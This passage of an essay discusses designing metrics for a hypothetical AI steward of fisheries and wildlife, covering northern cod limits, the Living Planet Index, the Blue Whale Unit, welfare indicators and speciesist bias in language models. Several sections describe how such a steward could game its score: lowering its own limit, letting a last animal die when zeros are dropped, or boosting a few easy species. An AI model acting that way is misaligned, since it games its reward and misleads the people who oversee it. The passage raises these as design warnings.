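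If he is right, the old limit was a poor guide to decisions. A stock that cannot reach 790,000 tonnes stays critical however well managers treat it, so they can no longer use its status to tell good management from bad. An AI steward with that limit might keep a fishery closed forever, waiting for a recovery that the sea cannot support.

The new method also has technical advantages. It accounts for the growth and survival of young cod as well as the number that hatch, and it follows national policy. The scientists looked for a stock size below which breeding starts to fail and found no clear one, even at the very low levels of the 1990s.

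But the argument about a changed ocean only loosely matches how the limit was calculated. The 2023 meeting averaged growth, survival and fishing patterns over the whole period since 1954, including the productive decades before the collapse. A limit designed for the new conditions would have used recent years. Starting in 1954 also captures little of the time before heavy fishing, since foreign factory trawlers arrived within about a decade. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, by Schijns, Froese and colleagues, describes half a millennium of sustainable fishing before the trawlers caused the stock to collapse.

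Regular, who led the assessment, criticized the method in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (2025) and recommended a limit based on the spawning biomass that produces half the maximum number of young. When he changed the model's assumptions about natural deaths, his preferred limit moved by 48,000 tonnes, while a limit at 40% of the biomass at maximum sustainable yield moved by about 260,000. The choice of years to average over could shift the biomass at maximum sustainable yield by about a million tonnes, and therefore the 40% limit by about 400,000, which is more than the new limit itself.

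Regular later told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the stock was above the levels at which its productivity is seriously impaired. But he objected to using such an unstable number to define serious harm, and thought it better suited to short-term catch advice. I find this persuasive because a limit should stay fixed as the stock changes, and this one has dropped by a quarter since 2023.

### Reopening the fishery

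The change of status led the government to end the moratorium in 2024. It set a commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes that year, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. The first decision looked risky at the time, because the 2024 assessment gave the stock a 42% chance of being below even the new limit by 2027 if nobody caught any cod. In 2025, when the government more than doubled the quota, the Government of Canada's *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025) described the stock as generally stable since 2017.

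In September 2025 the department set the line for the healthy zone at 80% of the biomass at maximum sustainable yield, which is twice the limit. The conservation group Oceans North calculated in *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) that this line was 270,000 tonnes below the old threshold for serious harm. It also noted that scientists set the limit, while the healthy line is set by managers, whom industry can influence.

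Prospects then improved. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the spawning biomass at 542,000 tonnes, or 2.3 times the limit, with a 70% chance that the stock is in the healthy zone. Capelin were near their highest level since their collapse, and fewer cod were dying of natural causes. But the 95% range for the biomass estimate, 423,000 to 696,000 tonnes, extends below the start of the healthy zone at about 475,000 tonnes.

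The estimates for past years have also changed a great deal. The next table gives the spawning biomass in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 425 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 342 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | – | 524 | 449 |
| 2026 | – | – | 542 |

The 2025 assessment showed a stock no larger than it had been three years earlier, but the 2026 assessment showed one that had almost doubled in four years, mainly because the scientists had cut their estimates for the earlier years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) warned that the model tended to underestimate the biomass, but a year later the department lowered its figure for 2025 from 524,000 tonnes to 449,000. The lower figure is 1.89 times the limit, so the stock was probably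 just short of healthy when the department first put it in the healthy zone.

The revision followed another conflict between measures. Scientists tag cod and count the tags that fishermen send back. Catches rose after the reopening but tag returns did not, which suggested that boats were taking a smaller share of the stock than the surveys and landings implied. Fishermen may have become less likely to return tags, or the surveys may be missing fish. The department doesn't know which. This time the scientists published the conflict and, for the time being, left out the more optimistic measure, the tagging data from 2020 onwards.

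They also warned in the 2026 assessment that the stock's perceived status has tended to improve "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone". The Government of Canada's announcement of the new quota, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), left out this warning and emphasised that the stock was healthy for the first time since 1992.

The critics overstate their case too. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) denies that the amount of cod has meaningfully increased, yet the latest assessment shows 60% more in 2026 than in 2024. Oceana's complaint about the benchmarks is much stronger.

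The new quota is moderate compared with those of the 1980s. Tyler Eddy, a scientist at Memorial University in Newfoundland, told Forward (2026) that harvesters were taking 5–7% of the stock a year, compared with a sustainable fishing standard of about 20%. That fits the 28,000 tonnes boats reported catching in 2025. The government gives a total harvest rate of 12% for 2026. Oceans North (2026) expects total removals, including recreational fishing, to rise by about 55%, to roughly 66,000 tonnes. If the catch is 64,000 tonnes a year, the department calculates a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 and a 5% chance that it will be critical.

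These odds can change when the model does. In 2025 the department estimated a 27% chance that a yearly catch of about 43,000 tonnes would leave the stock below the limit after three years. In 2026 it estimated a 3% chance for almost the same catch.

### Checks for an AI steward

An AI system that sets catches needs at least one stock measure that does not come from the fishery. Relying on logbooks is tempting because they are cheap and arrive every day, while surveys are expensive and easy to postpone. The northern cod model has no offshore trawl survey for 2021 or 2022, and later estimates of the 2022 biomass range from 284,000 to 541,000 tonnes. Designers could have the system lower the catch whenever a survey fails, so that nobody gains by cancelling one.

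When measures disagree, the system should report what each implies, not only a combined figure. Suppose a survey indicates 1 million tonnes of cod and catch rates indicate 2 million. If the system sets the catch at a fifth of the midpoint, it allows 300,000 tonnes, which is 30% of the stock if the survey is right. If it sets the catch at a fifth of the survey estimate, it allows 200,000 tonnes. If the catch rates then turn out to be right, the boats have lost up to 200,000 tonnes of catch for a year, but most of those fish are still in the sea. The two errors have very different consequences, and whoever approves the catch can't see this from a single average.

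The system should also show how far its estimate moves when someone removes one year or one source of data. In 1987 this would have shown how much the estimate depended on the 1986 survey. Assessors could then have examined that survey's result as closely as they had examined the disappointing ones before it.

Thresholds need a separate check, because a steward scored on the ratio of biomass to the limit can improve its score by lowering the limit. This can happen unintentionally if several models fit the data about equally well and the steward keeps the one with the best score, since that model will tend to set the limit too low. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The steward should therefore keep its limit fixed between scheduled reviews, and someone independent of it should approve any change.

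After a limit changes, the system should report the stock's status under both the old and new limits for some years, along with the biomass itself. For northern cod in 2026, the ratio of biomass to the limit would be 0.69 under the old limit and 2.28 under the new one. Canadian policy would call for as little fishing as possible under the old limit, while under the new one the government allows a catch of 59,000 tonnes. A minister who saw both ratios would know that the quota depends on accepting the new limit.

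## Combining many measures into one index

Successive estimates of the size of a single fish stock, northern cod, differed by hundreds of thousands of tonnes. A steward in charge of a whole sea would have uncertain estimates for hundreds of species. An index combines these estimates into one number, which makes a system easier to train and score. But the formula also determines how large a gain in one species must be to make up for a loss in another.

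### How the Living Planet Index works

The best-known wildlife index is the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) calculates and the conservation organisation WWF publishes every two years. According to ZSL's *Living Planet Index*, the 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species and shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022. A population is the animals of one species that researchers have counted repeatedly in one place.

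The calculation starts by dividing each population's size by its size the year before. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios, which means multiplying n ratios together and taking the nth root. The index begins at 1 in 1970, and each year

new index = old index × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the ratios. Suppose there are only two populations, each with 100 animals. One falls to 10 and the other rises to 190, so there are still 200 animals in total. The ratios are 0.1 and 1.9, and

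√(0.1 × 1.9) = 0.44,

so the index falls by 56%. The ordinary average of the two ratios is exactly 1, which would mean no change. For the index to stay level, the second population would have to grow to 1,000.

The geometric mean suits populations because they grow and shrink by multiplication. If one population halves and another doubles, the two changes cancel out in the geometric mean, whereas the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, a gain of 25%. A fall from 100 animals to 10 also brings local extinction much closer, and extra animals elsewhere don't reverse that. Someone who wants wildlife to persist in many places might therefore accept the 56% figure, while someone who cares about the number of animals would reject it.

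The real calculation averages in stages, as Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024) explain in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*. It averages population trends within each species, then species within broad groups such as birds, groups within regions, and regions within the three systems of land, fresh water and sea. The three systems count equally, but groups and regions with more known species get more weight. On land in Central and South America, for example, reptiles and amphibians have 48% of the weight, birds 39% and mammals 13%. If reptiles and amphibians declined by 80% there and nothing else changed, the region's index would fall by 54%, compared with 42% if the three groups had equal weight.

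The index team uses weights because researchers have counted far more animals in Europe and North America than in the tropics. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, estimated that the index fell 58% between 1970 and 2012 with weights and 20% without them. The unweighted figure mostly describes the animals that researchers happen to count. Weighting makes the index more representative of vertebrates in general, but it also makes the result depend heavily on a limited number of tropical records.

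### What a 73% decline means

The 73% figure is an average decline across wildlife populations, not the share of the world's animals that have disappeared, as newspapers often report, or the share of populations that are shrinking. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that 50% of the populations in the new edition declined, 43% increased and 7% were stable. The average decline is so large because the declines tend to be larger than the increases and often occur in groups that the index weights heavily.

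A few severe losses can greatly lower an index that uses a geometric mean. In an example from Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022), nine of ten populations stay the same and one falls by 99%, which lowers the index by 37%. The index can also understate a loss of animals. Between 1980 and 2017, black rhinos fell from 3,795 to 160 in Tanzania and rose from 30 to 50 in Botswana. The two countries together lost 95% of their rhinos, but the geometric mean fell by only about three-quarters because it gave both populations equal weight despite their different sizes.

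Comparing editions is misleading too. The reported decline was 69% in 2022 and 73% in both 2024 and 2026, but wildlife did not drop by four points in two years and then stabilise. Ritchie explains that each edition adds populations and recalculates the whole line back to 1970. The 2024 edition also excluded non-native species for the first time. Scoring a steward on the change between two editions would partly reward it for changes in the database.

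### Is the index biased downwards?

In *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index* (2021), Buschke, Hagan and colleagues tested whether random fluctuations alone could lower the index. They simulated sets of 500 populations for 50 years. Each population was equally likely to gain or lose a few animals every year, so the average size stayed the same, but the index fell by as much as 8%. This happened because equal gains and losses in animals are unequal as ratios. If one population goes from 100 to 110 and another from 100 to 90, the geometric mean of the two ratios is √(1.1 × 0.9), or about 0.995.

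Random changes in population size had a small effect on the index when Buschke and colleagues applied them to the starting sizes of 15,348 real populations. Changes of 3% a year lowered the index by 1.5%, and changes of 5% lowered it by 4.9%. The researchers found a larger problem in a second test, which kept each population's first and last counts but shuffled the order of the changes in between. The final index should have stayed the same, but it rose from 0.36 to 0.46. They traced the difference to the curve that the index team fits to each population to smooth out noise, which can give the wrong values for the start and end of a record. They still concluded that the large decline was real.

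Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, disputed the first simulation. They argued that the index should fall in that case, because the simulated populations drift further apart every year and would all eventually die out. When they simulated populations that fluctuated around a steady level, the index stayed flat.

But they found other biases. Many populations have only two counts, and counting errors don't cancel out in such short records. Suppose a population always has three animals. One pair of surveys records three and then five, and another records three and then one. The geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, so the index shows a 25% decline that never happened.

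Zeros cause more trouble, because nobody can divide by zero or take its logarithm. If a record contains a zero, the index team adds 1% of the population's average size to every count in it. A population that disappears is then recorded as falling about a hundredfold, and the size of that fall depends on the percentage chosen. Zeros are more common at the end of a record than at the start, because researchers rarely start monitoring a population that is already absent. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the final index rose from 33% of its 1970 level to 52%.

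Four counts of one viper population, from 1974 to 1977, could determine whether a whole region's index rose or fell. The vipers were the only reptiles or amphibians in the data for land in Europe and northern Asia in those years. With them, the region's index ended 17% below its starting level, and without them it ended 72% above.

The index team replied in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* (McRae, Marconi and colleagues, 2025). They had excluded the vipers since 2020. They also limit any population's change in one year to a factor of ten. Toszogyova and colleagues had switched this limit off, which exaggerated the effect of their corrections. To test whether sparse early data caused the decline, McRae and colleagues calculated the index from four different starting years: 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. It fell by 2.5% to 2.8% a year each time.

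McRae and colleagues' best argument is that the corrections remove far more data from some regions than from others. Removing zeros and then dropping records with fewer than five counts eliminated 18% of the land populations in Europe and northern Asia, but 79% of those in Central and South America. Wildlife may also be declining fastest in the places with the sparsest records. McRae and colleagues accept that zeros and sparse records affect the result, but point out that nobody has a complete count of the world's vertebrates to compare it with.

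The next table shows how much the final index depends on such choices. The studies used different editions of the data, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Change to the calculation | Index before (1970 = 100) | Index after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 42 | 80 | McRae and colleagues |
| Order of changes shuffled | 36 | 46 | Buschke and colleagues |
| Zeros removed | 33 | 52 | Toszogyova and colleagues |
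| Most extreme 10% of populations removed | 27 | 36 | Our World in Data |
| Populations with less than ten years of data removed | 27 | 60 | Our World in Data |

All five versions still show a decline, so the direction is fairly secure for the monitored populations as a whole. The size is not.

The treatment of zeros matters even more when the index is used to score an AI steward. If the designer removes zeros, a population that falls from ten animals to one cuts its own ratio to a tenth, but a population that falls from ten to none drops out of the calculation. The steward would therefore score higher if it let the last animal die. A designer who removes zeros would have to analyse extinctions separately, as Toszogyova and colleagues recommend.

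### The case for using it in policy

In another 2025 paper, *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, McRae, Cornford and colleagues on the index team defend its wider use. They argue that the index gives early warning because populations shrink before species become extinct. Governments have used it to judge progress under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on wildlife, and it helped to show that they had missed their targets for 2010 and 2020. The team found 513 policy documents since 2015 that mention the index.

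They also tested whether the index could detect a recovery by simulating past declines of 20% to 95%, followed by 30 years in which wildlife kept declining, stabilised or recovered. With at least 500 species, the index usually estimated the new trend accurately, and could do so within ten years if the change was sharp. But the simulation left out differences in data quality between regions and groups of animals. The same paper cites an analysis of country-level data in which only about a fifth of cases showed a strong decline with at least 70% certainty.

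This is a reasonable case for using the index as an alarm, but a weaker one for using it as a target. England has a legally binding target to increase the abundance of wild species by 10% in the longer term, and will measure progress with a similar index that includes insects and plants. The team acknowledges that either large recoveries in a few species or small recoveries in many could meet such a target. In a simple index of 1,000 species, a roughly sevenfold increase in 50 of them would raise the index by 10% even if the other 950 didn't change. An AI system given this target would look for the 50 species whose numbers are easiest to increase.

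### The Blue Whale Unit

Antarctic whaling shows what can happen when a combined measure, in this case the Blue Whale Unit, sets the limit. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* traces the unit to negotiations between whaling companies in the early 1930s. In the 1930/31 season, 41 factory ships and their catcher boats killed more than 40,000 whales and produced 3.6 million barrels of whale oil. The price collapsed, and the companies agreed to limit production.

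The unit was based on a blue whale, which was assumed to yield 110 barrels of oil, and other species were converted at their own yields. A fin whale gave about half as much. Under the rates that became standard, one unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The first overall limit, for 1932/33, was 18,584 units.

The blue whale unit was a sensible way to limit oil production. After the Second World War, governments also used it to conserve whales, and set a single Antarctic limit that was initially 16,000 units a season. But although two fin whales yield about as much oil as one blue whale, they cannot replace it in the blue whale population. The next table gives three imaginary seasons that all meet the limit exactly.

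| Season | Blue whales | Fin whales | Sei whales | Total killed | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 26,000 | 6,000 | 34,000 | 16,000 |
| Late | 0 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 56,000 | 16,000 |

An inspector who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing had changed. An AI system told to stay within 16,000 units would have complied in all three seasons.

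The shared quota also gave fleets a reason to prefer blue whales. One blue whale used as much of the quota as two fin whales and produced about as much oil, but catching it took one chase instead of two, which saved time when fleets were racing to catch whales before the season closed. Holt adds that companies paid gunners larger bonuses for larger or more productive species, which encouraged gunners to kill blue and right whales first.

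Income from fin whales then kept fleets hunting after blue whales became scarce. Suppose a fleet costs the value of 100 barrels a day to run. If it finds one blue whale every two days, it earns 55 barrels a day and would give up a hunt for blue whales alone. But if it also catches three fin whales a day, it earns another 165 barrels, so it stays at sea at a profit and kills every blue whale it meets. In the earlier fishing model, rising costs could protect a species before its last members died, but here the income from fin whales covers those costs.

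The unit was only one cause of the collapse. Blue whales were already depleted by 1937/38, when fin whales made up more than 40% of the catch, and separate limits for each species would also have failed if governments had set them too high. But a limit of zero for blue whales would have been easy to write as a separate limit, and a single total counted in units could not include one. Governments used the unit until 1972 and then set limits by species.

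### Counting protected land

In 2010 governments agreed to protect at least 17% of the world's land and 10% of its seas by 2020. The target, Aichi Target 11, also required protected areas to be well managed, fairly run, connected, and representative of different ecosystems. No formula combined these requirements, but area was by far the easiest to measure, so in practice it got almost all the weight.

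Barnes, Glew and colleagues, in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, argue that the target of protecting 17% of land rewarded governments for choosing large areas that were cheap to protect. A hypothetical country of 100,000 square kilometres is half desert and half lowland forest. Protecting a square kilometre costs $10,000 in lost farming in the forest and $100 in the desert. The government can meet the target for $1.7 million by protecting only desert. Protecting 17% of each habitat would cost about $86 million, or about 50 times as much, and would count the same toward the target.

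The evidence they collect from other studies fits this account. At least 40% of countries had protected 17% of their land. But over the previous decade, the network's representation of the world's ecosystems had improved only slightly, and no more than it would have if governments had chosen sites at random. More than a quarter of land ecoregions (areas with distinctive communities of species) and half of marine ones had less than 5% of their area protected. Over 85% of threatened vertebrates were not adequately represented, and only 30% of marine protected areas had enough capacity for effective management.

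These figures show that area was a poor measure of protection, but they don't show how much of the bad siting the target caused. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff had already reported in 2009 that countries tend to protect high, remote land, so the target probably reinforced an existing habit. It also motivated governments to expand their networks, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that its simplicity helped. They wanted its successor to drop area as a goal, but in 2022 governments agreed to conserve 30% of land and sea by 2030, though the new wording gives special attention to areas that matter for biodiversity.

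### The Red List Index

Barnes and colleagues prefer targets that refer to the fate of species, and cite the Red List Index as a better kind of measure. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species into categories by their risk of extinction. The index gives each species a score w, from 0 for "least concern" through 1 for "near threatened", 2 for "vulnerable", 3 for "endangered" and 4 for "critically endangered" to 5 for extinct. For N species,

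Red List Index = 1 − (sum of w) / 5N.

If ten species are all endangered, the index is 1 − 30/50, or 0.40. Moving one of them to "vulnerable" raises it to 0.42. When assessors reclassify a species only because they have better information, they also revise its past category, so the index, unlike northern cod's official status, doesn't show the correction as a recovery.

Adrian Newton, a conservation ecologist, warned in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for Monitoring Global Biodiversity Loss* (2011) that the index could become less informative if governments adopted it as a policy target.

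This could happen because the formula weights every step between categories equally. Moving a species from "near threatened" to "least concern" raises the index as much as moving one from "critically endangered" to "endangered". A steward with a limited budget would favor species close to a better category and have little reason to protect common ones. A bird that loses a fifth of its population in ten years will usually remain in "least concern", because the threshold for "vulnerable" is normally a 30% decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. Newton warned of what could happen under pressure, which is weaker evidence than the whaling record. But the pressure has grown since he wrote, because the Red List Index is now a headline indicator for global biodiversity goals.

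### Choices for a designer

A designer can set a floor for each component, below which the steward must not let it fall. Suppose an index for the herring system is the geometric mean of herring, cod and seabirds, each starting at 100. If herring rise to 400, seabirds fall to 25 and cod don't change, the index stays at 100. A floor of 60 for each component would rule out that fall in seabirds, however many herring there were.

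Each floor needs its own survey, which costs money and can produce a false alarm. If a steward has 20 floors and each survey has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm in 64% of years. Waiting for two bad surveys in a row for the same floor reduces this to about 5% for any given pair of years, but delays the response to a real decline. A floor for one rare species can also close a whole fishery if boats take that species as bycatch. Floors can conflict, as the separate targets for cod and herring did, so the designer has to rank them in advance.

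Publishing a breakdown alongside the index is a relatively easy way to show what the total hides. A table of blue, fin and sei whales would have revealed the substitution between species that the Blue Whale Unit hid. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) warns that the global average hides local details. But a long table is harder to understand than one number, and people on each side of a dispute can quote the row that suits them. Nor can all the data always be published. Deinet and colleagues had to keep 5,005 of the 34,836 population records in the 2024 edition confidential under agreements with the people who supplied them. Publishing precise locations can also help poachers. A breakdown by species and region avoids some of these problems, but outsiders then can't check every figure.

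The designer can also report an index but leave it out of the reward. The steward then gains nothing by multiplying a few easy species, and a fall in the index can still prompt people to investigate. But the system needs another objective, such as a steady catch within the floors, and it will not try to improve wildlife beyond them. Officials may also find it harder to win support without a single number to aim for.

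An agency can select for the index even if the index is not part of the reward, for example by training ten versions of a steward and deploying the one with the best index score. To avoid this, it would have to choose between the versions on other grounds and consult the index only afterwards, to look for damage that the floors had missed.

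## Judging how animals fare and teaching it to a language model

A minimum population for each species stops a steward from trading seabirds for herring, but it doesn't measure how well the animals live or die. A poultry barn can hold the planned number of hens while half of them are lame. The herring system's purpose included a quick death for the fish that boats catch, and none of the measures so far covers that. To score it, someone has to work out what is good or bad for an animal that can't tell them.

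### Letting animals choose, and making them pay

The simplest way to judge how animals fare is to offer them a choice. In 1965 a British government committee advised against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages because it looked uncomfortable. When Hughes and Black let hens choose in 1973, the birds preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended.

A hen's choice between two floors shows which one she prefers, but not how strongly. Researchers therefore make the animal work for each option, for example by pushing a heavy door, and compare its effort with how hard it will work for food.

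In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) measured how hard mink would work to reach different resources. They gave sixteen mink access to seven compartments. Six each held one resource: a pool of water, a raised platform, a second nest, a tunnel, toys, or new objects to explore. The seventh was empty, to check whether the mink just wanted more space. As the researchers made the doors heavier, the mink worked hardest to reach the pool.

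Next, the researchers locked the mink out of some compartments for a day at a time and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. It rose by about a third when the mink lost the pool and by about half when they went without food, a difference small enough to be chance. It didn't rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. The mink still wanted to swim after about 70 generations in captivity. But these mink had already used a pool, so the hormone result shows the effect of losing one, which may be worse than never having had one.

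Behaviour such as limping, play or repetitive pacing gives further evidence. Harding, Paul and Mendl (2004) taught rats that one tone meant food and another meant an unpleasant noise, then played tones pitched between the two. Rats living in unpredictable conditions were less likely to treat an ambiguous tone as a sign of food, much as anxious people tend to expect the worse outcome.

The Five Domains framework, which David Mellor and Cam Reid published in 1994, organises evidence about an animal's welfare. Assessors examine the animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and behaviour, and use all four to infer the fifth domain, its mental state. The framework makes it harder to overlook a problem, such as boredom in a well-fed animal, but assessors must still judge what the first four domains imply about the fifth.

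### Validating a measure of something nobody can observe

Researchers cannot observe a hen's feelings directly, so they cannot check a hormone level against them as they would check a thermometer in boiling water. In *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* (2023), the philosopher Heather Browning instead relies on robustness, meaning agreement between measures that work in different ways. If researchers change a condition that should affect how an animal feels, and several of these measures change together, the feeling may be the common cause.

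Danbury and colleagues (2000) offered lame and healthy chickens two feeds, one of which contained a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamest ate the largest share. McGeown and colleagues (1999) had found that lame chickens crossed an obstacle course faster after receiving the same drug. Pain explains all of these results, although a limp alone could be a mechanical problem and a preference for one feed could have many causes.

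Agreement between indicators is only convincing if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three indicators has a 20% chance of rising when an animal feels no worse. If their errors are independent, all three will rise by mistake in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of those cases. But if all three respond to exercise, they could rise together in up to 20% of them. Cortisol has this weakness, because it also rises when animals run or mate. Agreement also can't prove that an animal feels anything at all, so researchers have to argue for that separately.

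A validated indicator of welfare can stop tracking welfare when an AI steward is rewarded for improving it. A steward rewarded for low cortisol could breed hens that produce less of it, without making the hens feel better. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. As with an index, a designer can keep some indicators out of the reward and use them to check the rewarded ones.

### When an animal's choice misleads

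Animals can judge unfamiliar options badly. Marian Dawkins (1977) found that hens that had lived in battery cages at first chose a cage over an outdoor run, but came to prefer the run once they had experienced it. A system that acted only on their first choice would have kept them in cages.

Animals also choose what they want now, even when it will harm them later. Breeders have selected meat chickens for fast growth, and the parent birds would become obese and often lame if they ate as much as they wanted. Farmers therefore restrict their feed, which leaves the birds hungry, and they would choose more food every time.

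Animals make some choices because a cue misleads them. Mayflies lay their eggs on asphalt roads, where the eggs die, because asphalt reflects polarised light as water does. Choice tests also compare only the options the experimenter offers, so the cage a hen prefers may still be bad for her.

Fish can take choice tests too. Zebrafish normally prefer a tank with gravel and plants to a bare one. Lynne Sneddon found that zebrafish injected with acid moved to the bare tank if its water contained a painkiller. Nobody can run such tests on wild herring in a net. A steward would have to rely on experiments with captive fish and record something a crew can observe, such as how many minutes the herring stay alive on deck.

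### Decoding calls with AI

AI could make some of these signals much cheaper to collect. Briefer and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,414 calls from 411 pigs between birth and slaughter and trained a neural network that distinguished calls made in good situations from those made in bad ones with about 92% accuracy. A steward could therefore use a microphone in a barn to detect trouble at any hour.

But the researchers had to decide beforehand which situations were good or bad, counting suckling as positive, for example, and castration as negative. The network learned to recognise situations that people had already judged, so its accuracy measures agreement with those judgements and doesn't solve Browning's problem. The network would be more informative if, in a new situation such as a different type of pen, the pigs' calls resembled those from castration and their injuries and hormone levels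 also got worse.

More ambitious projects aim to decode what animals communicate. The non-profit Earth Species Project has trained a model called NatureLM-audio on animal sounds paired with text, and it can identify some species that were not in its training data. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) sets a much higher standard for communication, requiring a machine to use the animal's own signals in several contexts and get a response that researchers can measure. Even a machine that met this standard might learn only about food, danger and mates.

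### Species bias in language models

A language model that ran a farm would get most of its ideas about animals from human writing. *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of how AI systems reproduce speciesism, which means treating animals worse because of their species. Four of the five image classifiers it tested were 21 to 46 percentage points less accurate on hens and pigs in factory farms than on free-range ones, because the training photographs mostly showed animals outdoors. An AI steward that used such a classifier could fail to recognise animals kept indoors.

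They also questioned Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements. It said that killing a cat was wrong but killing a pig was okay. Its answer about fish depended on the verb, even though the fish dies either way. It called killing a fish "bad" but said that to "harvest fish" was okay.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 1,003 remarks, such as praise for a durable pair of buffalo-hide boots. On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned remarks about fur most often (49%) and remarks about meat least often (28%), which matches Western custom. When asked to continue sentences about killing or eating animals, they went along with it 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins.

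The 34% is hard to interpret because most people think leather boots are acceptable, and a model that agrees with them has learned common opinion accurately. Its agreement is an error only if common opinion is wrong, as the researchers believe. The different results for pigs and dogs are stronger evidence of bias, because it is hard to find a difference in the animals' capacity to suffer that would justify them.

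Most of the models expressed less speciesist attitudes than Americans do on a standard questionnaire. But in a scenario with two sinking boats, they nearly always chose to save one person rather than 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than adults or children. When a person and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities and only one could have a medicine, the models had no preference, whereas people favoured the person. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that models give weight to intelligence rather than species. If so, the models could give too little weight to herring, whose welfare depends on whether they can suffer and not on how clever they are.

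Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* summarises another early test, which found more protective answers about elephants and dolphins than about rodents, shrimps and sardines.

Tse and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment* that standard alignment methods will not correct this, because they make systems follow human intentions, preferences or values and largely disregard animals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, an animal's interests count only if a rater thinks of them. The test results fit this argument. Three successive Claude models condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the speciesist remarks, and Gemini's rate fell with each version. The experiments in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* suggest that safety training may even make models attribute less mind to animals.

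### Training a model for compassion

In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to teach concern for animals directly to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained one version on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and news reports, in which institutions benefit from considering animal welfare and helpful AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals. They trained another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, a method called instruction tuning.

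The researchers wrote ANIMA, a set of 26 questions, to score the results. One question asks for strategies to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. Another model grades each answer as pass or fail on whichever of 13 ethical dimensions apply, such as whether the answer considers the foxes' interests, offers less harmful alternatives, admits uncertainty and gives practical advice. The score is the average across dimensions.

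Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, so Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both versions on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated training examples | Score after documents | Score after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents initially led by 36 points, but their lead shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The initial comparison was also uneven, because the documents were much longer and the model learned from every word of them, while in the other condition it learned only from the answers. The model therefore trained on 5.12 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text with the documents, 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the other condition. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the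 effect of the amount of text.

In the last column, training that had nothing to do with animals raised the score by 11 points. The original model scored 10% before any training in answering questions, and ordinary question-and-answer training raised that to 17–20%. ANIMA therefore partly measures how well a model answers questions.

The later training did not necessarily remove everything learned from the documents, even though documents about animals no longer beat instruction tuning. In a separate comparison, one model was trained on documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density, and both were then trained on 5,000 unrelated examples. The animal-welfare model scored 56% and the urban-density model 45%. The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion towards people, whom its documents had never mentioned, but it gave less practical advice, which would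 matter for a steward deciding what to do in a barn.

The grader is another weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the training documents and graded the answers, and nobody has checked its grades against those of human experts. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents by three models, training on Gemini's led to a score of 47%, compared with 37% for Grok's and 38% for Claude's. They suggest that Gemini writes better training data. As the grader, it may also give higher grades to answers that resemble its own writing.

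The documents also contain invented research. The template specified an authoritative tone and realistic statistics. One sample memo says a park in Singapore reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65%, although Singapore has no wild foxes. A model trained on such documents may become more compassionate but also learn false things about animals.

Small changes in wording can also affect what a model learns. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), researchers varied ten features of animal-welfare writing one at a time and trained a still smaller Llama model on each version. Nine of the ten features had a statistically significant effect on the positions the model took.

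### Knowledge, concern and outcomes

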